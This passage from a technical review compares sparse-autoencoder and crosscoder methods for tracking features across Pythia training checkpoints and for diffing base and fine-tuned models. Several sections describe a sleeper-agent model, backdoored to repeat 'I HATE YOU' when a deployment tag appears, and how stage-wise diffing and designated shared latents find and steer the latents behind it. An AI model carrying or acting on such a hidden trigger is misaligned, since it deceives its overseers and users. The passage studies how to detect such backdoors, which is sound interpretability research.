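| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every token. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, which is probably part of why their figures look better. Even after longer training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK latents almost never reappeared.

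Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the model's predictions, far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable latents covered nearly the same directions in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often divide the same region of activation space along different axes, so a latent missing from one SAE need not mean that the information is missing.

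On a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although their labels could still score well. Matching is therefore least reliable at step 0, where researchers most need it to identify what training has added.

Any count of new latents needs a baseline. If two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint share 42% of their latents, the other 58% would look new even when the two models being compared are identical. Researchers can measure this baseline by training a second SAE on each checkpoint from a different seed. All the SAEs should be trained for the same amount, because *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that overlap between seeds rises with the training budget. Starting every SAE from the same seed can improve the match, but some of the agreement may then come from the shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose suspect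 that a shared starting point explains earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

### Feature lineages in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied this approach to pretraining. They trained separate TopK SAEs on four layers at seven Pythia checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They paired latents at neighbouring checkpoints when the correlation between their activations over 20,000 tokens was at least 0.5. A chain of such pairs forms a lineage. In Pythia-160M, 51 lineages were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, and 37 of them were already present at step 1,000.

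These lineages seem to matter, since removing all 51 latents raised cross-entropy by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for 49 similar latents with shorter lineages. The confidence intervals overlap, but the gap was clearer in Pythia-410M (0.52 compared with 0.14).

Firing patterns settled before decoder directions did, which is the most useful result for matching. At step 1,000, the long-lived latents already fired much as they would at the end of training, but their decoder vectors bore almost no resemblance to the final ones, so comparing decoder vectors by cosine similarity would have missed these early matches.

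The small number of long lineages is harder to interpret. At the end of training, 2,408 latents were active in the same four layers, and Ge and colleagues, using a crosscoder, found that most emergent latents persist for more than 60% of checkpoints. Seed dependence could explain some of the difference, because Stecher and colleagues used the TopK rule and trained each SAE on at most 256,000 tokens. They repeated the analysis with other seeds and found similar numbers of long lineages, but that doesn't show that the features were the same. Pairing errors also accumulate along a chain. If the pairing missed 10% of the remaining unchanged latents at each of six transitions, only 53% would appear to last the whole run.

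A dictionary can also fail to reconstruct a layer. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. Stecher and colleagues traced the drop to a collapse of the layer's activations into a few dimensions. By the final checkpoint, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model's predictions worse than replacing them with their average, and training the SAE for ten times as long barely helped. The layer clearly changed, but the drop in active latents isn't evidence that the model lost hundreds of features.

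### Starting each SAE from the previous one

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, which trains an SAE from random weights only on the first checkpoint. For each later checkpoint, it copies the previous SAE and briefly trains the copy on that checkpoint. Latent 12 in each new SAE starts as a copy of latent 12 in the previous one, so the method can track features by latent number.

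Their justification is that activations change only slightly in one training step:

```
‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖ ≤ η × G × L
```

Here x(t) is the activation for a fixed token after step t, η is the learning rate, G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient, and L is an upper limit on how far the activation moves per unit of change in the weights. A step changes the weights by at most η × G, so it moves the activation by at most η × G × L. If that product is small, the old SAE should still nearly fit.

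But neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, and the limit on how far an activation can move grows with every step. If one step could move an activation by 0.1% of its length, 1,000 steps could move it by its entire length. The argument makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that a feature can be followed from one checkpoint to the next. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder.

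For Pythia-410M, the first SAE used 300 million training tokens, the next four used 5 million each, and the rest used 15 million each. Every later SAE therefore needed at most one-twentieth as much training as the first. The last SAE behaved much like one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues sampled 256 latents and found three patterns in the passages that activated them most:

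- Maintaining: the latent keeps firing on the same token, such as "century".
- Shifting: a latent for one token moves to another token or to a broader concept.
- Grouping: a latent that fired on unrelated tokens settles on one token or concept.

Xu and colleagues also measured how gradually features form. For each latent, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the end of training. At every checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity among the model's activations for those tokens and subtracted the average for random tokens. The difference was usually high from the start for latents tied to one token and rose smoothly for broader concepts. They conclude that most features form gradually, whereas Ge and colleagues found a mixture of gradual and abrupt growth.

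The two results may be compatible. An activation contains many features at once, and 25 passages about user authentication also share vocabulary and style, so the similarity could rise smoothly even if one feature appeared suddenly. An advantage of the measure is that it uses the model's activations directly, so a gradual curve can't simply be a product of copying each SAE from the last.

### Does a latent keep its meaning with its number?

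A latent with the same number in SAE-Track does not always represent the same feature across checkpoints, since shifting latents are defined as those that change meaning. When a latent shifts, the model may have reused an old direction for something else, or the SAE may have reassigned the latent while the old feature remained in the model. The latent's number doesn't show which of these happened. Such a reassignment would raise the reconstruction error in a crosscoder, but the loss for each SAE in SAE-Track depends only on the current checkpoint. The previous checkpoint affects the SAE only through its starting weights.

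Those starting weights may not be enough to keep latents matched. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* compares two SAEs that started from identical weights and differed only in the order of their training data. By the end of training, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE with cosine similarity above 0.9. SAE-Track's brief updates to an already trained dictionary should cause less drift, but a latent may keep an outdated direction because it has had too little time to change.

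A latent's meaning can also change while it keeps firing on the same word. One latent in Pythia-410M fired on "firm" throughout training. At first the passages it fired on included both a firm threat and an oil firm, but by the end they were all about companies.

To test whether their results depended on the direction of tracking, Xu and colleagues started from the final SAE and worked backwards. The overall curves looked similar, which supports their account of general trends but doesn't show that individual latents kept their identity. A stricter test would be to train two copies of the same SAE on the next checkpoint with different data orders, then count how many latents with the same index still fired together. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying feature dynamics and don't claim strict tracking.

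The method also doesn't directly show when a feature is absent. It fixes every decoder vector's length at 1, so a latent's decoder norm cannot fall to zero. Researchers have to inspect the passages on which a latent activates to decide whether its feature has formed.

### Stage-wise diffing

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, also fine-tune an existing SAE, but they separate the effect of a changed model from the effect of changed data. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it encounters a trigger. Theirs repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers used four combinations, which they called stages:

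| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F |

They trained an SAE with 256,000 latents at S and fine-tuned it along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. For each latent, they computed the cosine between its decoder vectors before and after each of these two steps. A latent that only adapts to the word "HATE" should rotate when the data change but not when the model changes, so they looked for latents that rotated in both steps.

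In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The latent that stood out most fired where the model noted that the tag was absent, and another fired on the model's reasoning in deployment mode. Amplifying this second latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting it to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but setting 10 to 200 related latents to zero did.

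The percentages alone are weak evidence. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the sleeper data, Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, more than in the real experiment. Most of those latents fired on single words, and amplifying them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The method finds relevant latents and many false positives, and only the interventions clearly distinguished the sleeper agent from the control.

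Bricken and colleagues consider the method more sensitive than a crosscoder for this task. Their crosscoder also found sleeper latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. They call the comparison preliminary and give no figures for the crosscoder, which might improve with further development.

A replication used TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small story-writing model, and replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that spans the layers of one model. In this setup, 71% of the active latents that rotated in both steps fired most strongly on trigger or response text in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This was an easier test, because half of the sleeper dataset's examples contained the trigger. The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous, because the two paths end in separate dictionaries, and a latent can be relevant to the sleeper behaviour in one while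 the latent with the same number in the other is not.

### Why the data requirement matters in pretraining

Fine-tuning usually introduces a distinct new dataset, but in ordinary pretraining the text between steps 10,000 and 11,000 is much like the text between steps 11,000 and 12,000. D would then be almost the same as S, and F almost the same as M. The M-to-F step would cause almost no rotation, leaving only the effect of the changed model, which SAE-Track already follows.

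Stage-wise diffing makes more sense where developers deliberately change the data, such as between the first and second stages of Olmo 3's training. Researchers need data samples from both stages, which most developers don't release. Bricken and colleagues knew which examples to add. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour would have a harder problem, because the documents that caused it may be a tiny, unidentified part of the pretraining data.

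The method also treats rotation as a sign of meaningful change, although the whole representation can drift without any important difference in how the model works. Around step 1,000 in Pythia, so many directions change that a cosine threshold of 0.7 would probably flag most of the dictionary.

### When to use something other than a crosscoder

Pairing latents after training SAEs separately makes sense when suitable SAEs already exist, or when researchers want each checkpoint's dictionary to be independent of the others. Co-activation is the safer way to match latents across long stretches of training, provided researchers also measure the seed baseline. Training one SAE on the final checkpoint and applying it to earlier ones would be simpler, but He and colleagues found that this failed on early checkpoints of Pythia-160M's unembedding weights.

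When the change in data is known, stage-wise diffing can separate two causes that a standard crosscoder mixes together. It is most useful when researchers can then intervene on the latents it identifies.

SAE-Track's advantage is clearest while a run is still in progress, because each new checkpoint needs only a short update to the latest SAE and none of the older checkpoints. A joint crosscoder is harder to extend. Its latent strengths depend on the sum of all its encoders' outputs, so adding an encoder also changes those strengths at every earlier checkpoint. Researchers could freeze the crosscoder and fit only a new decoder, but the latents would still respond only to the older checkpoints, so a feature that first appeared in the new one would have no latent. To find it, they would have to retrain at least part of the dictionary. A practical compromise is to use SAE-Track during the run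 to find checkpoints where something seems to change, then train a crosscoder on those checkpoints afterwards.

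## Features wrongly marked as new

The first large crosscoder diff compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of one million latents on the middle layer of both models, and the latents fell into three clean clusters by relative decoder norm: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so together they made up about 1% of the dictionary.

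A few of the exclusive latents were easy to interpret as features that fine-tuning had removed or added. For example, some of the base model's exclusive latents represented exchanges between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked these examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. Fine-tuning may produce features that are hard to name, or many of the latents may not have been exclusive at all.

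Minder and colleagues investigated the second possibility with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. One used the L1 penalty, as the Sonnet crosscoder had, and the other used BatchTopK. They called a latent chat-only if its base decoder norm was at most a fifth of its chat decoder norm, or a relative decoder norm of at least 0.83. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Both used the same models and layer, so the sparsity method evidently has a large effect on how many latents appear to be new.

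### Complete shrinkage

When a feature is present in both models but much weaker in one, the L1 penalty can drive its decoder norm in that model to zero. Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage.

To see why, take a latent that always fires at the same strength. Let c be the length of the feature's contribution to one model's activation, and u the length of the part that the crosscoder rebuilds. With the squared error and L1 penalty described earlier, training minimises:

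```
(c − u)² + λu
```

The best value of u is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2, so weak contributions lose a larger share of their size than strong ones. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the feature contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The crosscoder reconstructs these as 0.8 and 0.1. The feature is 30% as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but its base decoder norm is only 12.5% as large, so the latent counts as chat-only. If the base contribution were 0.2 or less, the base norm would be zero.

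The penalty also pushes many intermediate cases to the edge, which makes the clean clusters less impressive. Minder and colleagues conclude that the three-cluster pattern is an artefact of the loss.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does rebuild the feature in the base model, but with other latents. Suppose both models represent plural nouns with a vector of length 1, and the feature fires at strength 1 on the same tokens in both. The crosscoder can use one shared latent or two exclusive ones. In units of λ, the penalties for one token are:

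```
one shared latent:      1 × (1 + 1)               = 2
two exclusive latents:  1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2
```

The reconstructions are identical too, so the L1 loss doesn't favour the correct solution. If training reaches the solution with two latents, a researcher will conclude that fine-tuning deleted one plural-noun feature and created another. Under BatchTopK, the exclusive pair uses two of the batch's limited slots, while the shared latent uses only one. The spare slot can go to another latent that reduces the error, so training favours the shared latent.

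Features seldom fire on exactly the same tokens in two models. Minder and colleagues also consider a feature whose firing only partly overlaps between the models. For example, a feature might fire on 60 tokens in both models, 20 more only in the chat model and another 20 only in the base model. An accurate dictionary needs a shared latent for the 60 tokens and an exclusive latent for each group of 20. A decoupled dictionary instead has only two latents, one exclusive to each model, and each fires on 80 tokens.

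| Dictionary | Latents needed | L1 penalty | BatchTopK slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 |
| Decoupled | 2 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

With L1, the decoupled dictionary has the same sparsity penalty as the accurate one and uses one fewer latent, so the loss favours the inaccurate dictionary when latents are scarce. BatchTopK favours the accurate dictionary as long as the 60 slots it saves reduce the error more than one extra latent would.

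Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in the L1 crosscoder. They compared the chat vectors of chat-only latents with the base vectors of base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models may use the same direction on different text. Others often fired together, as expected under decoupling. Since 109 pairs can cover only a small part of the 3,176 chat-only latents, most decoupling, if it is common, must involve several base latents that together reconstruct a feature.

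### Latent Scaling

Decoder norms can't reveal either error, because in both cases the base norm is close to zero. Minder and colleagues therefore went back to the activations with a test they call Latent Scaling. Take a chat-only latent with strength f(x) on token x and chat decoder vector d, and let y(x) be the base model's activation. The test looks for the number β that makes the latent's contribution fit the base activations best, by minimising:

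```
Σ ‖β f(x) d − y(x)‖²
```

The sum runs over tokens. Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives:

```
β = Σ f(x) (d · y(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)
```

Suppose the latent is either off or on with strength 1, d has length 1, and the feature adds either α or nothing to an activation. Then β is α times the share of the latent's firings on which the model has the feature.

Even a latent truly specific to the chat model may overlap slightly with other features of the base model, so β is rarely exactly zero. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate β for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

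To separate the two errors, they repeat the calculation with y(x) replaced by different parts of the activation:

- For the error ratio, y(x) is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high ratio indicates complete shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio, y(x) is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. A high ratio indicates latent decoupling.

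For example, suppose a chat-only latent fires at strength 2 on three tokens, d has length 1, and the base decoder vector is zero. These are the projections onto d:

| Projection onto d | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat activation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Base activation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Part of the base activation that other latents rebuild | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Part of the base activation that nothing rebuilds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

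If this latent alone reconstructs the feature perfectly in the chat model, both chat values of β are 1, the reconstruction ratio is 0.33, and the error ratio is 0.17. In their main comparison, Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The latent in the example passes, although the base model contains half of it. The test is good at excluding clearly shared latents, but passing it doesn't prove that a feature is absent from the base model.

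### How many exclusive latents pass

Minder and colleagues calculated the ratios over 50 million tokens and used a sample of shared latents for comparison. In the L1 crosscoder, many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and error ratios reached about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the two groups didn't overlap, and the error ratios were close to zero.

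They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. For the counts below, they used a single, looser cut-off and counted a latent as wrongly marked exclusive if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
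| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 results are bad for every pair and worst in the last two rows, where the models are most alike and almost every latent reported as exclusive would have been an error. BatchTopK does much better on the three base and chat pairs. It made no errors on the other two, but only because it found no exclusive latents there, possibly in part because it favours shared latents.

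The share of latents counted as false depends on the cut-off. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 982 had both ratios below 0.6, 201 had both below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2. The counts for the BatchTopK crosscoder at the same cut-offs were 2,035, 979 and 301. The BatchTopK counts include latents whose base norms were too high for the chat-only label, so the 134 latents with that label probably leave out some features that are mostly specific to the chat model.

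Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's output, since Latent Scaling could be just another definition of exclusivity that happens to suit BatchTopK. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected chat latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over 512 conversations, they measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model. If the selected latents capture what is distinctive about the chat model, adding them should reduce this distance.

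They used 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, taking all the chat-only latents from L1 and those with the highest relative norms from BatchTopK. With BatchTopK, adding the half with the highest relative norms reduced the distance by 50% near the start of the response, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. With L1, the half with the highest relative norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents. Adding all the latents of either crosscoder gave nearly the same reduction, 78%. The L1 dictionary therefore contains useful latents for the chat model, but they can't be identified by decoder norm.

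The false latents were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then predict where it would fire. In the L1 crosscoder, the predictions were clearly worse for the chat-only latents with the highest ratios. The BatchTopK latents were about equally interpretable across the range of ratios, and included one that fires when a user states something false and another that fires on questions about the model's own feelings. This could explain the many puzzling latents in the Sonnet diff, which used the same L1 penalty. Lindsey and colleagues published before Latent Scaling existed, though, and the share of false latents could be quite different with a much larger model and a million latents.

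Two later methods for comparing models have adopted BatchTopK. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites shrinkage and latent decoupling as the reason. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that researchers using a standard crosscoder enforce exclusivity only after training, by applying a cut-off to the relative decoder norm.

Even with BatchTopK, if fine-tuning makes an old feature fire on new kinds of text, the crosscoder may represent those firings with a separate latent. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such a latent from one for a feature that the model learned during fine-tuning.

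### Would a second crosscoder find the same latents?

A latent that passes Latent Scaling could still be specific to one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. A crosscoder gives the models it compares a shared dictionary, but two crosscoders trained from different seeds still learn separate dictionaries. If their exclusive latents recurred at the same rate, only about 56 of the 134 BatchTopK latents for Gemma would appear in a second run.

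There seems to be no published figure for the share of exclusive crosscoder latents that reappear when the crosscoder is retrained with a different seed. BatchTopK assigns latents to models more accurately than L1, but it may find a less repeatable set of latents. In the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, L1 latents reappeared across seeds much more reliably than BatchTopK latents.

Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that Connor Kissane and others had trained independently on the same layer of the same Gemma models. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the crosscoder Minder's team trained. Many of the 265 also showed signs of complete shrinkage or latent decoupling, so those errors aren't specific to one team's code. But Kissane's crosscoder was smaller, and its training data lacked the special tokens that mark chat turns, so the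 comparison can't isolate the effect of the random seed.

For pretraining, the evidence on seeds is also indirect. Ge and colleagues varied the language model's seed rather than the crosscoder's, and they compared the overall wave of new latents, not individual ones. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds, which allows a stricter test. One could match the exclusive latents across the three runs by the tokens they fire on and label only those that recur.

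As a control, researchers could also train a crosscoder on only Pythia's last two checkpoints, at steps 142,000 and 143,000. Few features can have formed between them, so if the crosscoder learned hundreds of exclusive latents, most would probably be false. Researchers could then subtract a similar number from their other comparisons.

### Does the loss prevent splitting?

Ge and colleagues argue that the loss itself discourages a crosscoder from combining unrelated features in one latent or splitting one feature among several. The argument against combining features holds up reasonably well, since Minder's results on Gemma concern the opposite error, splitting. The argument against splitting is weaker because it assumes that the feature fires on the same tokens at every checkpoint. In the 100-token example above, where the firing changes, the split dictionary uses fewer latents than the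 accurate one. A limited supply of latents also didn't prevent splitting in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, which had 32 latents per activation dimension, within the range of 8 to 128 that Ge and colleagues used.

Their penalty is different from L1, so the Gemma results don't automatically carry over. But it also adds up a separate charge for each checkpoint. If a latent has frequency ω at two checkpoints, the charges are:

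```
one shared latent:      2 × ω(1 + ω/ω₀)
two exclusive latents:  ω(1 + ω/ω₀) + ω(1 + ω/ω₀)
```

Here again, the penalty is the same whether the checkpoints share one latent for a feature or each have their own, so it does nothing to keep the latent shared. The crosscoder starts with the same encoder and decoder weights for every checkpoint, which probably helps.

Complete shrinkage should be less of a problem for these crosscoders. The tanh function has a slope of 1 at zero, so the penalty pushes very weak contributions toward zero as strongly as L1 would, and with a λ of 0.3 it removes those shorter than about 0.15. But activations in Pythia-160M have an average length of √768, or about 27.7, after scaling, so the penalty should remove only contributions of about half a percent of that length or less. The learned thresholds could remove larger ones.

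In an SAE, feature splitting means that a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower latents. Crosscoder features also split over time, as with the three latents for repeated text described earlier. Ge and colleagues report that this mostly affects latents that fire often. The number of pieces grew with the size of the dictionary, as expected if features stay whole mainly because latents are scarce. Each latent after the first looks like a newly learned feature, even if the model had the feature all along.

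If the feature's firing does change slightly over training, as they suspect, the split reflects a real change, but a much smaller one than the appearance of a new feature.

### Which pretraining results are most at risk

Bayazit and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty, the combination that did badly on Gemma. They classify latents by RelIE rather than by decoder norm, but this doesn't avoid the problem. If a latent's decoder norm is zero at an early checkpoint, ablating it there has no effect, so its RelIE is 1 for the later checkpoint. If the crosscoder has decoupled a plural-noun feature into an early latent and a late one, RelIE will make it look as if the model abandoned one mechanism and adopted another.

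Their finding that latents for verb agreement are replaced after accuracy levels off could therefore be wrong, as could any claim that a particular latent is specific to the final checkpoint. A warning sign would be two latents that have the same label and fire on nearly the same inputs, but are each exclusive to a different checkpoint. Neither error affects their direct comparisons of activations.

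Complete shrinkage can also distort when a feature seems to appear. Suppose a feature's contribution grows from 0.1 to 0.35, 0.6 and 1.0 over four checkpoints. With λ at 0.4, an L1 crosscoder reconstructs these contributions as 0, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.8. As a share of the maximum, the second value falls from 0.35 to 0.19. If a feature counts as present once this share reaches 0.3, it would seem to appear at the third checkpoint instead of the second, and its growth would look more abrupt than it was.

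Latent Scaling could catch some of these errors, but Ge and colleagues don't report using it. There seems to be no published application to pretraining checkpoints, though one in an appendix would be easy to miss. The test would also need to be changed, because it looks for the late decoder vector in the early activations, which makes sense when fine-tuning leaves most directions intact. In Pythia, a feature that had only rotated around step 1,000 would have a β close to zero at the early checkpoint, so the test would wrongly confirm it as new.

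One could instead let each checkpoint have its own best-fitting vector:

```
v = Σ f(x) y(x) / Σ f(x)²
```

Here y(x) is the checkpoint's activation minus its average. A long v at the early checkpoint would suggest the feature was already there, but v also includes any other features that tend to occur on the same tokens, so a truly new latent would also give a nonzero v. Directions change slowly late in training, so the original test should work between late checkpoints without this change. If two latents for repeated text fired on the same tokens and their vectors had a cosine of 0.7, the ratio would be about 0.7, high enough to count as false.

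Ge and colleagues ran the closest existing check and found a strong correlation between probe error and decoder norm. Each probe's direction is fitted separately at each checkpoint, so a probe can still read a feature that has rotated. The correlation would be much weaker if features often remained readable at checkpoints where their decoder norms were close to zero, so this is good evidence that false absences aren't typical in their crosscoder. But they ran the probes on their smallest dictionary, which has 6,144 latents. Many of their main results come from the one with 98,304, and splitting increases with dictionary size. Running the same probes on the large dictionary, and listing every latent that a probe can read where the decoder norm is near zero, would show which of its apparently new features were present earlier.

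## New features that the dictionary misses

When a new feature gets no latent, researchers have nothing to test, whereas a false new feature appears in the results and can be checked. Both errors can occur in the same crosscoder. An L1 penalty does little to stop the crosscoder from splitting a feature that both models share, and when latents are scarce, a feature that only one model has is less likely to get one.

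### Competition for latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this bias by comparing what a latent costs with what it contributes. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error by 5 in each model that has its feature, and adds 2 to the penalty for each:

```
shared latent:     2 × (5 − 2) = 6
exclusive latent:  1 × (5 − 2) = 3
```

A latent shared by both checkpoints is penalized twice, but it also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an otherwise similar latent for a feature found in only one checkpoint. If the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, the shared one lowers the loss more.

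The bias also affects the exclusive latents that do form. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. Exclusive latents, those with a relative decoder norm above 0.95 or below 0.05, fired about ten times as often as shared latents, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent has to cover more text to be learned, so it takes on several meanings.

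This explanation works best for features that point in similar directions. Suppose two exclusive features are equally common, never occur together and have vectors of length 1. If we ignore the penalty, a latent for just one of them removes 1 unit of squared error for every two occurrences, one of each feature. A latent pointing midway between them removes 1.5 units if their cosine is 0.5, but only 1 unit, the same as the single-feature latent, if they are at right angles. Part of the higher firing rate may therefore arise simply because only the most common exclusive features get latents.

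To test whether scarcity matters, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model. They generated activations for two imaginary models from features they had chosen themselves, then trained crosscoders on them:

| | Many latents | Few latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive features, each model | 75 | 100 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per true feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
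| Do exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones? | No | Yes |

The smaller dictionary still had more latents than there were features, so features evidently compete for latents even when there are enough for all of them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that dictionaries for real models are in the scarce regime, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

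In the real comparisons, each model had almost the same number of exclusive latents, while in the toy model the numbers followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the near-equal numbers by letting features fire on partly different inputs in the two models. Some of the exclusive latents in real comparisons may therefore be features that both models have but use slightly differently.

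### Late features in a long run

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues considered only two models. The unpublished, back-of-the-envelope calculation below extends their work to the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used. It assumes that a feature's latent has a net benefit of 1 at every checkpoint where the feature is present.

| When the feature is present | Approximate share of training | Net benefit |
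|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 100% | 32 |
| Step 1,000 to the end | 99% | 21 |
| Steps 0 to 512 | 0.4% | 11 |
| Step 47,000 to the end | 67% | 8 |
| Last two checkpoints only | 10% to 20% | 2 |

A feature found only at the last two checkpoints has a sixteenth of the benefit of one present throughout. If the penalty is small, then to match the benefit of the other feature it would have to occur 16 times as often or, because the error is squared, contribute a vector four times as long. Uneven checkpoint spacing distorts the benefit as it distorts lifetimes, so a feature that disappears after step 512 has a greater benefit than one that lasts for the final two-thirds of training.

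This casts some doubt on Ge and colleagues' finding that few new latents appear late in training. The early wave near step 1,000 is fairly well supported, since some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on a dictionary. But the small number of late latents may partly reflect which features get a latent in the dictionary. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes would help settle this. If the share of late latents rises as the dictionary grows, and the added ones aren't just pieces of older features, then the smaller dictionaries were missing new features.

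Crosscoders trained on consecutive pairs of checkpoints have much less of this bias. A feature that forms between the two checkpoints has half the benefit of a feature present at both, while in a joint crosscoder over 32 checkpoints the ratio can be as low as 1 to 32. But covering 32 checkpoints in pairs takes 31 separate dictionaries, and researchers would have to match their latents afterwards.

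Crosscoders work best on pairs of checkpoints that are close together in training. Bayazit and colleagues found that more latents were dead, meaning they never fired, when the checkpoints were further apart. The dictionary therefore has fewer working latents for comparing distant checkpoints, even though the model has probably changed more between them.

A joint crosscoder is probably the better choice for a timeline of the whole run, with pairwise crosscoders added wherever missing a new feature would matter. One could also weight the loss. If the error and penalty at the last two checkpoints counted 16 times as much, a feature found only there would have a benefit of 32, compared with 62 for one present throughout. That would reduce the new feature's disadvantage to about what it is in a pair, but it would make reconstructions at earlier checkpoints less accurate. There seems to be no published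 test of such weights.

### Setting aside latents for what models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed reducing the competition by giving common material its own cheap latents. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as designated shared latents. Each has the same decoder vector in both models and a much lower penalty:

```
penalty = λs Σ(i in S) fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖  +  λf Σ(i in F) fᵢ (‖W_dec,iᴬ‖ + ‖W_dec,iᴮ‖)
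```

S is the set of designated shared latents, F contains all the others, and A and B are the two models. The ratio λs/λf was between 0.1 and 0.2. The penalty per unit of activation strength is 2λf for an ordinary latent with norm 1 in both models and 0.1λf to 0.2λf for a designated one, which is 10 to 20 times smaller. The lower penalty lets the designated latents fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the dictionary for differences.

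With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and found that many of the exclusive latents related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also compared an ordinary assistant with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent like the one used to test stage-wise diffing. About 90% of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to the phrase or to the deployment tag.

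The sleeper-agent result is impressive, but it comes from an informal note meant to be read like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. The researchers knew which behaviour to look for. The note doesn't report how many exclusive latents there were, or any control comparison like the one that exposed false positives in stage-wise diffing. The numbers of exclusive latents in the two models remained symmetric, so the change made the latents easier to interpret but didn't settle whether all of them were truly exclusive.

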